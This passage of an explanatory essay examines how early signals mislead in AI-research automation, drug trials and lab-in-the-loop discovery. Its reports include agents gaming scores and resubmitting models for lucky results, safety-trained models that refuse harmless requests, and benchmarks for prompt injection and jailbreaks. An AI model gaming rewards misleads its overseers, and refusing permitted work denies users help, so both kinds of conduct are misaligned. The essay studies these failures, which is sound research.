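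*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives after carefully tuning all eleven. Much of the alternatives' reported advantage came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used set-up, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. Compared with the tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved benchmark results.

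Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers could reverse during a single run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss curves often cross at that stage. When they do, researchers who compared the optimisers earlier in the run would have picked the wrong one. Magnusson and colleagues had found no such problem when comparing datasets. Researchers could choose between them as well with partly trained models as with fully trained ones that had used the same computing power. Whether researchers can safely stop a run early seems to depend on the kind of idea they are testing.

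Qiu and colleagues got a different result when they varied model size. They tested three of the newer optimisers, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, and used rules to adjust two settings, learning rate and weight decay, as the models grew. All three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Without the rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that Muon also kept its advantage in longer training, with AdamW needing 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text to match it across most training lengths.

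The largest test comes from the chip company NVIDIA, where Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*) trained a model that has 72 billion parameters and uses 8 billion at a time. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, even with twice as much text in each batch, which often makes training less efficient. Wen and colleagues' curves had predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The NVIDIA result is a reason to distrust a decline in Muon's advantage extrapolated from models below about a billion parameters, though it doesn't directly refute the prediction, because the two studies used different kinds of model and different batch sizes.

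Muon's model had a lower loss than AdamW's and averaged higher on coding tests (63.5% against 59.0%), but it averaged lower in mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). A reward based on loss would have favoured Muon for both coding and mathematics.

Khona and colleagues also found a flaw that became serious only in larger models. The usual version of SOAP relies on slightly outdated information about the gradients. In a model with 621 million parameters, this made the loss spike early in training, but the spikes died down and the model trained successfully. At 8 billion parameters, training broke down. With a reward computed only from the smaller model's final loss, researchers could easily have missed the problem, although the spikes were visible in the full loss curve.

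### Tests that fail for the wrong reason

An early signal can also mislead at full scale when the measurement is too easy to satisfy. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that write regression tests, which check that a bug does not come back. The agents received real software with an unfixed bug and a description of the bug. A good regression test fails while the bug is present and passes once it is fixed.

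The agents could check only that a test failed on the buggy code, because their copy of the software did not include the fix. In 1,255 attempts, they produced 722 tests that ran and failed on that code, as a developer would want. Yan and colleagues then applied a final criterion that they had hidden from the agents. Each test had to pass on the repaired code, and pass again when they repeated the run. It also had to keep failing after they made an unrelated change to the buggy code.

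Of the 722 tests that failed on the buggy code, only 208 (28.8%) met the sealed criterion. Nearly all of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the bug, so they still failed once it was fixed. A good test must fail on the buggy code, and checking for this raised the success rate from 16.6% of all attempts to 28.8%. But rewarding that failure would have given full reward to 514 useless tests.

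Many developers hope to learn more by having another model read the agent's work and judge its quality. Yan and colleagues tested whether such judges add anything to the visible result and the cost of the attempt, which a developer already knows. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the visible result and cost together gave 0.83.

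Judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the figure by 0.014 to 0.023, which could be due to chance. Letting one of them reason before scoring did not help. A judge with 32 billion parameters raised it by 0.050 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.081). Simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run its own test, gave much of the same gain without a judge. When the baseline included these counts, the largest judge added only 0.020.

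The large judge was more useful where the visible result was least informative. Among the 722 tests that failed on the buggy code, 42.0% of those it scored above the median met the sealed criterion, compared with 17.2% of the rest. Its scores would be valuable for choosing which tests to examine first, though more than half of the high-scoring tests did not meet the criterion.

A judge can also look better than it is. When Yan and colleagues gave the large judge the visible result, its standalone AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.83, mostly because it could repeat what the developer already knew. The exact figures may not apply to other work, since 91% of the successful tests came from two of the seven software projects, and the main comparison used judges from one model family.

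### From animals to patients

In animal experiments, a mouse substitutes for a patient, and the measurement in the mouse often substitutes for the disease. In 2024 Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues reviewed 367 treatments tested in animals for 54 human diseases. Half reached a study in people, 40% reached a randomised trial, and 5% received regulatory approval.

When there were studies in both animals and people, positive results agreed 86% of the time. The approval rate can still be 5% because many early human studies are small and measure markers, so their agreement with animal studies shows only that one early signal predicts another. The 86% figure also leaves out treatments that were never tested in people.

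In human drug trials, phase I mainly tests safety, phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and phase III usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. An industry analysis of trials from 2011 to 2020 found that 52% of drugs moved on from phase I, 29% from phase II and 58% from phase III.

The first results for AI-designed drugs follow the same pattern, though with a higher success rate in phase I than the industry's. Among trials finished by the end of 2023, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded in phase I but only 4 of 10 in phase II. With ten drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The comparison with the industry is also inexact, because the industry's figures include drugs dropped for commercial reasons among the failures.

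If the early advantage is real, a likely explanation is that chemists can measure many of the properties that make a molecule safe, such as how the body absorbs it and what else it binds to, so an AI system has plentiful data to learn from. Far fewer experiments have shown whether blocking a particular protein relieves a disease in people. One of the more promising drugs is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase II trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose, and lung capacity is itself a surrogate for survival.

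### What good predictors have in common

The most accurate forecasts use the same measurement at both scales. Small models predict the loss of large ones better than they predict benchmark results, and Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 39% of benchmark tasks improved predictably with scale. To connect loss to benchmark results, they rely on a finding that models with the same loss have much the same abilities, but this holds only for models trained on the same data. Loss is therefore a safer signal for a new architecture than for a new dataset, which can lower the loss by resembling the validation text.

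Small or early experiments also predict full-scale results better when researchers adapt the experiment to each idea, or find conditions under which the choice of settings matters less. This explains much of the disagreement about optimisers and the gain from low learning rates. Adapting each experiment takes a lot of computation when a generator tests thousands of ideas, but skipping this step hurts unusual ideas most, because the standard settings suit methods that resemble existing ones.

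The differences between ideas must also be large compared with the noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured the signal in a range of benchmarks as the gap between the best and worst models, and the noise as how much a model's score varied near the end of training. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether small models would rank datasets correctly, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure did so on its own. Researchers can easily improve this ratio by averaging scores from several points near the end of training or by dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark.

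The 25 text collections in *DataDecide* differed a great deal. The later ideas in an evolutionary search differ much less from one another, while the noise stays the same, so small runs would probably rank them less reliably.

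## What happened when AI research systems optimised early signals?

The easiest early signal to get is a rating of the written proposal, which a person or a language model can give in minutes without running anything. Such ratings have proved a poor guide to which ideas work, which is the main reason to run experiments. But systems that optimise the results of small experiments have had other problems.

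### What ratings on paper missed

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out, without revealing its source. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far weaker than those of 2026, had generated the other 24. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method, and they spent an average of 103 hours each.

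Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, scored the resulting papers and code. Reviewers from a similar pool had already scored the same ideas as written proposals.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
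| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas started ahead on all four measures and ended behind on all four. With only 43 ideas, chance could explain the final gap, but it is unlikely to explain the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores, which was statistically significant on every measure.

Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, used too much computing power, or had been compared only with weak methods. Six of the AI ideas had also originally included evaluations by human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

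The ratings were also poor at identifying the better ideas within each group. In most cases, an idea's score as a proposal correlated only weakly with its score after it was carried out. For excitement about AI-generated ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. That estimate is based on 24 ideas, but it gives no reason to think that rewarding exciting proposals would lead to better research.

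In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of life-science hypotheses on assessments of research quality. After two rounds, its average score from an automated judge had risen from 4.86 to 5.39. As a later outcome, they checked how many hypotheses had a concrete link to research published after the model's training data ended. The rate was 6.3%, compared with 2.5% for GPT-6 and 2.3% for Claude Opus 5. This is encouraging, but those are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. A hypothesis can also match later research and still be false.

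### Scoring ideas by running them

In their 2026 study, Si and colleagues scored ideas by their experimental results. One of their two research problems was to train a small language model faster. The other was post-training, the stage after a model's main training. Each post-training idea was a way to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model at mathematics within a fixed time, and its reward was the highest accuracy the model reached on a set of validation problems.

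Evolutionary search did well on both problems within ten rounds.

| | Starting program | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time to reach the target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from the best student in a Stanford course that assigned the same problem. The search's 0.6-point lead over the student means little, because 69.4% was the highest of 500 scores on the same validation problems and probably includes some luck. But luck can hardly explain the 21-point gain over the starting program. The winning idea was a simpler training rule with carefully tuned settings.

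The second row of the table is a small test of a surrogate, because the search rewarded low loss rather than speed. When Si and colleagues ran the best idea under the contest's rules, it cut training time by 45%, so optimising the surrogate also improved the measure it replaced. The contest's leading human entry was still about nine times as fast as the search's best idea.

Nobody knows whether these ideas would help larger models, because Si and colleagues did not test that. The contest model has 124 million parameters. According to *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), most public evidence on automated AI research comes from models of about that size.

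### A higher average and no better best

Reinforcement learning produced a different result when Si and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose ideas for the same two problems. The model's average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics problem and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the training-speed problem, but the best reward in each round fluctuated without improving.

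On the training-speed problem, the generator had learned to repeat two simple ideas. One was to replace the model's method of rescaling its internal signals with another standard method, and the other was to average the model's weights from several points in training. Versions of these two ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last. The generator also wrote much less reasoning before each proposal.

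The zero reward for failed runs helps explain this. The starting program had a loss of 3.255, so an idea that ran but left the loss unchanged earned a reward of 1 ÷ 3.255, or about 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141, which gives a reward of about 0.318. Compared with the starting program, a failed run therefore lowered the reward about 27 times as much as the best idea raised it.

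Suppose the generator can choose between a safe idea that always runs but improves nothing, for a reward of 0.307, and an ambitious one that matches the search's best result, 0.318, whenever it runs. If the ambitious idea runs 90% of the time, its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.318 = 0.286, which is less than the safe idea's. It would have to run more than 96% of the time to be the better choice. Complicated ideas failed more often, and proposals that followed long reasoning were consistently less likely to run.

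By the same arithmetic, the rise in the average from 0.194 to 0.246 could have come entirely from the generator making fewer coding errors. If every idea that ran had only matched the starting program, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did.

But the zero can't be the full explanation. On the mathematics problem, the gap between the starting program and the best idea was much larger. An idea that reached 69.4% accuracy would have earned more on average than a safe one at 48.0%, even if it ran only 70% of the time. The best reward still did not improve there either. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the average, and Si and colleagues point to similar losses of variety in models trained on mathematics and coding.

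Average performance is the wrong target for research in which one excellent idea can make up for a hundred failures. In the evolutionary search, GPT-5's ideas that needed new code had an average loss of 3.894 on the training-speed problem, much worse than the 3.254 for ideas that only changed settings. But its best idea needed new code and had a loss of 3.170, compared with 3.195 for the best idea that only changed settings. The search could make use of this because it built on the best ideas regardless of how badly the others had done.

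Evolutionary search used stronger models than the reinforcement-learning runs did, so this comparison doesn't prove that it is the better method. Si and colleagues also tried three remedies for the loss of variety: showing the generator earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising repetition. The penalty kept the ideas varied, but none of the remedies clearly improved the results in the early rounds, and the researchers stopped those runs.

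The reward in this case scored each idea correctly, but it did harm by leading the generator to stop proposing some kinds of ideas. A trial of one drug has no close parallel to this. The case also differs from CAST because only the variety of ideas got worse.

### From small models to a production model

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project that tracked ideas further from their original setting. The project studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

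The score was the performance gap recovered:

(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Each term is a performance measure, such as accuracy. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% after learning from correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap, and one that leaves it at 60% recovers 0.

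The task was to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings and code. They scored 0.97 at a total cost of about $18,000.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test questions worked like validation data, and repeated attempts may have inflated the 0.97. In both this study and Si and colleagues' study, models also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers blocked or disqualified the methods they discovered.

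Tests on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and coding. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

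Finally, the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify this method as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective. The method that reached 0.97 has therefore apparently not been tested in production.

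One attempt is not enough to conclude much. The method needed clear preferences between responses from the larger model, but the researchers asked for them in a simple way that produced only weak ones. A better way of asking might have made the method work. Even so, the researchers could predict little about what would happen at production scale from nearly closing the gap between two small models.

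The agents in this study also drifted towards the same ideas, although nobody was updating their weights. The 0.97 came from a version in which the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, and reached almost three times the human score. The agents in *Athanor* (2026), which worked on post-training, also settled early on one recipe. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that three teams of agents working in parallel on different parts of a small training program made seven accepted improvements in 93 experiments. A single agent made none in 100 and never proposed the first change that the teams found. Agents therefore seem to need deliberate support to keep their ideas varied in search, as well as in reinforcement learning.

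### Gains that vanish and gains that reverse

The gain disappeared on the production model, which is a failure to transfer, and turned into a loss on the coding test, which is a reversal. CAST was also a reversal, because the drugs raised the death rate. Drugs like gefitinib, which shrank tumours without lengthening survival, are closer to a failure to transfer.

When people skip the final test, it matters most whether an idea merely fails to transfer or has the reverse effect. If it fails to transfer, they waste the effort of adopting it, but if its effect reverses, they end up worse off than if they had done nothing. Even with a final test, people may not be able to distinguish the two cases if the test is small. For example, a result of +0.5 points that is within the noise could reflect a modest gain, no effect or a slight loss.

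The effects of ordinary training choices can also reverse between a small problem and a larger one. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let one AI agent design an image classifier over about a hundred experiments. On a benchmark with ten kinds of image, blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. With a model about four times as large and a hundred kinds of image, the same technique raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The effects of two other choices also reversed. One of those effects was only 0.13 points on the small benchmark and could easily have been noise. The agent had still carried all three settings over to the larger problem, and it retested them only after a person told it to.

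These reversals happened because a method that worked in one setting was harmful in another. In CAST, by contrast, the marker improved and the outcome worsened in the same patients. Two other studies more closely resemble CAST.

### A reward that favoured a harmful change

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a generator to propose changes to the training of small language models. Reinforcement learning might need 25,600 proposals, and testing them all, at 45 hours of processor time each, would have cost more than $16 million. The generator's reward therefore came mainly from a signal that was cheaper than a small experiment. Another language model read a record of 100 past experiments and predicted how much each proposal would help. After training the generator, the researchers measured the real results.

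At several points in training, Lin and colleagues ran the generator's current proposals on tasks not used in training. The predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time at first, but only 37% of the time by step 128, which is worse than chance. Training had moved the generator towards proposals that the predictor overrated, and the old experiments provided little evidence about them.

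One of these proposals was to change how much text a model called NanoChat processed before each weight update. None of the 100 experiments had tested this change. The predictor gave it a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, but its real effect on the same scale was about −1.46. Its share of the generator's proposals for NanoChat rose from about 30% at the start to 79% by step 64.

In a second version, Lin and colleagues paused training three times, ran some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and added the results to the record. The first batch included seven proposals with the NanoChat change. Five of them made the model worse, and the predictor then began to give proposals with that change lower ratings.

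| | Record never updated | Record updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly at step 128 | 37% | 61% |
| Share of NanoChat proposals with the harmful change at step 64 | 79% | 8% |
| Average real gain on NanoChat at step 96 | −10.8 | −1.9 |

The gains in the last row are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Negative numbers mean the proposals made its predictions worse.

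As in CAST, the expected benefit turned out to be a harm, and this was discovered only because someone measured the outcome. But encainide and flecainide did suppress extra heartbeats, whereas the predicted gain on NanoChat never existed. The predictor was wrong about one change, and training multiplied the error.

It is also less clear that the training did harm overall. The untrained generator's proposals for NanoChat already had an average gain of −11.3, so training on the old record left them about as bad as before. The fixed predictor was useful elsewhere. Lin and colleagues tested a version with 200 past experiments in the record, also never updated. Across the four families of ordinary language models, it raised the average gain from −7.9 to +14.8 by step 96, close to the +17.1 of the version with updates. A builder who looked only at the overall average would have been pleased with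 the reward and might have missed the problem on NanoChat.

A correct measurement could also lead the generator to make worse proposals. In another variant, Lin and colleagues chose at random which proposals to run. One proposal replaced part of the attention mechanism in a model called OLMo and reduced the loss by 1.43% on the task where they tried it. The predictor then began rewarding the same change on other OLMo tasks. By step 96, this change accounted for 53% of the proposals on the OLMo tasks held back for testing, where it made the models worse, with an average gain of −16.4.

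The worst results came from a simpler method. Lin and colleagues trained the generator to imitate the 114 past proposals that had produced real gains. On ordinary language models, its average gain fell from −7.9 without training to −23.0, the clearest case here of training on good early results doing worse than no training. The share of proposals that did harm fell slightly, from 70.4% to 66.5%, so the average must have fallen because the bad proposals became much worse. On another type of language model, imitation made little difference. With only 114 examples, the generator may have learned what successful changes looked like without learning when to use them.

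The real outcomes on the held-out tasks were the losses of models with fewer than 500 million parameters after short training runs. These were final outcomes only relative to the predictions. It is still unknown whether the improved generator's ideas would help anyone train a large model.

### Learning from laboratory readouts

Biologists have begun to connect idea generators to laboratory experiments. Most of these systems learn by reading earlier results or updating a separate predictor, and few retrain the language model itself. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested whether language models use earlier results when choosing which genes to disrupt in a series of experiments. Every model did better with those results than without them, and a system trained specifically to learn from them did better still.

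The study with the most informative follow-up is *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, Google Research, 2026). AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a protein. In each of three rounds, the researchers made about 1,000 strands, mixed them with magnetic beads coated in the target protein, pulled the beads out and counted the strands that came out with them. The agents then used the results to design the next batch. Each round took about ten days and cost about $3 per strand.

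The early signal was enrichment, which is how much more common a strand is on the beads than in the original mixture. A strand can become enriched by binding to the target, but also by sticking to the beads or to proteins in general. The researchers therefore tested the same strands on bare beads and on other proteins.

For myoglobin, an oxygen-storing protein in muscle, the raw signal and the corrected one moved in opposite directions in the second round.

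| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands enriched at least twofold | 6.5% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| New designs that bound myoglobin, after correction for the beads | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Binders that bound only the intended target | 75.0% | 19.1% | 72.4% |

The agents had filled much of the batch with G-quadruplexes, compact four-stranded folds with a strong electric charge, which stuck to almost anything. The same kind of design worked well on thrombin, a blood-clotting protein with grooves that naturally hold such folds. The share of new designs that bound to thrombin rose from 0% to 26.0% in the second round.

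The myoglobin case is the closest here to CAST in structure. The measurement really did improve, as the heart recordings had, but the outcome the researchers wanted got worse because of an off-target effect. If the researchers had rewarded raw enrichment alone, the second round would have looked like a success and the agents would have had good reason to design more G-quadruplexes. The consequences were very different from those in CAST because nobody depended on the strands and the extra measurements exposed the problem within the same round. The agents identified the cause from the data without human help and moved most of the third batch to other shapes.

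Laboratory feedback did not produce all of the improvement over the three rounds, since the researchers also switched to a more specialised design system after the first. But software scores would have been a poor substitute for that feedback. Cutts and colleagues tried to predict the binders in the third myoglobin batch with 12 scores from existing software. The scores that took the target protein into account did no better than chance. The only useful ones estimated how stably a strand folds, which doesn't indicate what it will bind.

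Other teams have run longer loops. *Agentic Discovery of Cryomicroneedle Formulations* (2026) describes a model whose prediction errors fell as researchers updated it after each of ten batches of laboratory measurements, 106 in total. In *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), five rounds of results led a system to drop some peptide designs and return to others it had abandoned. That project also included measurements in organoids, small pieces of lab-grown tissue that come closer to conditions in a patient than a binding test does.

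Cutts and colleagues later checked the aptamers' enrichment scores by measuring how tightly each of eight thrombin strands bound at different concentrations. The results agreed closely with the scores, with a correlation of 0.90. However, the strongest binders were strands that the agents had adapted from published designs. These strands needed concentrations of 25 to 133 nanomolar to occupy half of their targets, while the entirely new designs needed more than 1,000 nanomolar.

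## How should an intermediate research reward be designed?

Every early signal has errors, so a builder has to design the reward in a way that limits the damage they do and brings them to light. The medical failures and the experiments with idea generators support four rules:

- Reward several different signals, and keep another back as a test.
- Disqualify ideas that do harm elsewhere.
- Add early results to the final outcome in the reward instead of replacing it.
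- Follow a random share of ideas to the final outcome, including some that scored badly.

Extra signals and disqualifying checks are fairly cheap because they use quick measurements. Anything that involves the final outcome is slow and expensive.

### Reward several signals and hide another

The drug torcetrapib improved two cholesterol readings but raised the death rate. The warning signs were in blood pressure and potassium, which measure something different from cholesterol. The designer of an intermediate research reward likewise needs signals that no single trick can raise all at once, and at least one test that is kept out of the reward.

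*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a large test of this approach at Anthropic. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models (2 to 7 billion parameters), including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into helping with harmful requests). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a model for about 30 minutes. In total they proposed 1,601 methods.

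The reward for a method came from three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model's score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, while another closes 50% on all three. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 63% to 50%, but the lower geometric mean, 43% to 50%. A method scores zero overall if it leaves any benchmark at or below its starting point.

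The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept a held-out benchmark for each behaviour under a user account that the agents could not access.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for its goal. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though none had more than 14 billion parameters. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the response. In these tests, the agents' methods did better than no training for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

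Chen and colleagues chose which methods to test on the larger models and on Petri by taking those with the highest rewarded scores and picking whichever did best on the held-out benchmark. The held-out scores of the chosen methods are therefore probably slightly inflated. Petri was still an independent test because the researchers didn't use it to select anything. Each time builders use a held-out test to choose between ideas, it becomes a little more like a reward, so they need another test in reserve.

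The researchers then tested rewarding only one benchmark, the one for prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction that someone has hidden in the data it is processing. The PDF version of the study gives the winning method's results on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Used in the reward? | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
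| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

In the main run, the agents were rewarded on the first three benchmarks together and closed 79% of the gap by geometric mean. Methods that worked on all three therefore existed, but a team rewarded on only one had no reason to look for them. If InjecAgent had been the only held-out test, the winning method would have seemed to work generally, so one held-out test may not be enough.

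A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three teams' respective benchmarks. But when the researchers tried each team's winner on three measures the team had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, one measure rose and two fell.

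A reward based on several benchmarks can still miss an important difference. In two more runs, the researchers let agents train a method only if another model judged it novel enough. For sycophancy, the winning novel method beat the ordinary winner on the rewarded benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audit, where it was barely better than no training. For power seeking, the novel method did much better in the audit.

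High scores also brought diminishing returns. For deception and for prompt injection, the researchers audited four methods each from different places in the rankings. On Petri's deception scale, where 10 is worst, the winner scored 5.7, slightly worse than the 5.4 of a method near the middle. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Four methods per behaviour are too few to establish a general pattern, but a builder could use a held-out test in this way to decide when to stop optimising.

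Each extra signal adds to the work of scoring every idea. A geometric mean also penalises ideas that are excellent in one respect and ordinary in others, and it becomes very strict when there are many signals. When the researchers later scored ten behaviours together, they took the geometric mean of the improvements in only the behaviours that improved, then multiplied it by the share that improved, so one failure no longer reduces the whole score to zero. Improving all ten behaviours by 20% earns 0.20, as does improving five by 40%.

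Adding benchmarks also doesn't stop agents from looking for lucky scores. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better result. Only one such method reached the top three for its behaviour. Builders can reduce this problem by retraining the leading methods from scratch and scoring them on new questions.

### Disqualify ideas that do harm elsewhere

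In the invented heart example, the drug prevented 18 deaths by suppressing extra beats but caused 50 in another way. Combining benefits and side effects in a single score could let a large enough improvement in the marker hide a serious harm. A gate prevents this by disqualifying any idea that fails it, regardless of the idea's score.

In the main runs, Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

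Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long searches on larger models, using Petri's ratings of ten behaviours as the reward. They added four gates to these searches, each aimed at a way of scoring well without becoming safer. A model may produce gibberish, which gives the auditor nothing harmful to object to. It may behave well only when it recognises an audit. A method may improve most behaviours while making one worse, or it may make the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

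The refusal gate, which rejects submissions that refuse harmless requests, made by far the most difference. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.02, where 100 is perfect, but failed this gate. The best accepted submission scored 21.61. The rejected submission did better on nine of the ten behaviours, and every submission that scored between the two also failed the gate. On a 72-billion-parameter model, 12 rejected submissions outscored the winner, and all 12 refused too much. The top four of these had also become worse at school mathematics.

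A search without the gates would therefore have chosen a model that looked much safer partly because it was less helpful. In the single-benchmark jailbreak experiment, one rejected method left a model answering only 6% of harmless prompts.

The gate also ruled out a trade that some developers might accept, which is a higher refusal rating in exchange for a model that is much harder to misuse. The submission that scored 48.02 had an average refusal rating of 1.87, compared with 1.01 for the untrained model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 means that a model is too cautious about requests that could serve good or bad ends. Gates are best suited to harms that a builder would not accept in exchange for any benefit.

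A gate is also limited by how well it measures ability. The tests in the main runs had 200 or 300 questions each, and a method could lose about 11 to 13 percentage points before it failed. All ten of the winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points, yet all ten passed the gate. The researchers accept that the gate could rule out a collapse in ability but could not show that ability was unchanged.

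The usual check of Prentice's criterion has the same weakness. Larger tests help, but the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a loss of 3 points instead of 12 takes 16 times as many questions.

Medical researchers often reverse the burden of proof by running a non-inferiority trial, in which they must show that a new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin set in advance. If a builder set that margin at 5 points, a method with an estimated loss of 10 points, give or take 7, would fail because the true loss could be much larger than 5. Good ideas would also fail more often in small tests, which gives the builder a reason to run larger ones.

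Optimisation can exploit measurement noise in a gate as well as in a reward. The winning submission on the 72-billion-parameter model passed the refusal gate by 0.001. After hundreds of attempts, some submissions will pass only by luck, so builders should repeat the gate tests on the finalists with new data.

Gates can't detect harms that nobody has thought to measure. One low-ranked method for reducing deception passed every gate and improved every benchmark in its reward. As in the surrogate paradox, deception still got worse on an independent measure, the Petri audit, where the method scored 8.1 compared with 7.5 for the untrained model, a statistically significant difference. Anthropic also acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that the tests didn't cover.

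### Add early rewards without replacing the final one

A research reward can work like accelerated approval. The builder gives credit for a promising early result, then takes that credit back once the outcome is known.

Computer scientists call adding such bonuses reward shaping, and a carelessly designed bonus can teach a program the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a learning program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to circle near the start and collect the bonus on every lap.

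Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every situation s a potential, Φ(s), which is a rough estimate of how promising it is. The bonus for moving from s to the next situation, s′, is

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ is 1, riding towards the goal earns exactly as much as riding back costs, and a full circle earns nothing.

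Over a whole sequence of steps, nearly all the bonuses cancel. Each situation's potential enters the total once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. With n steps, only the two ends remain:

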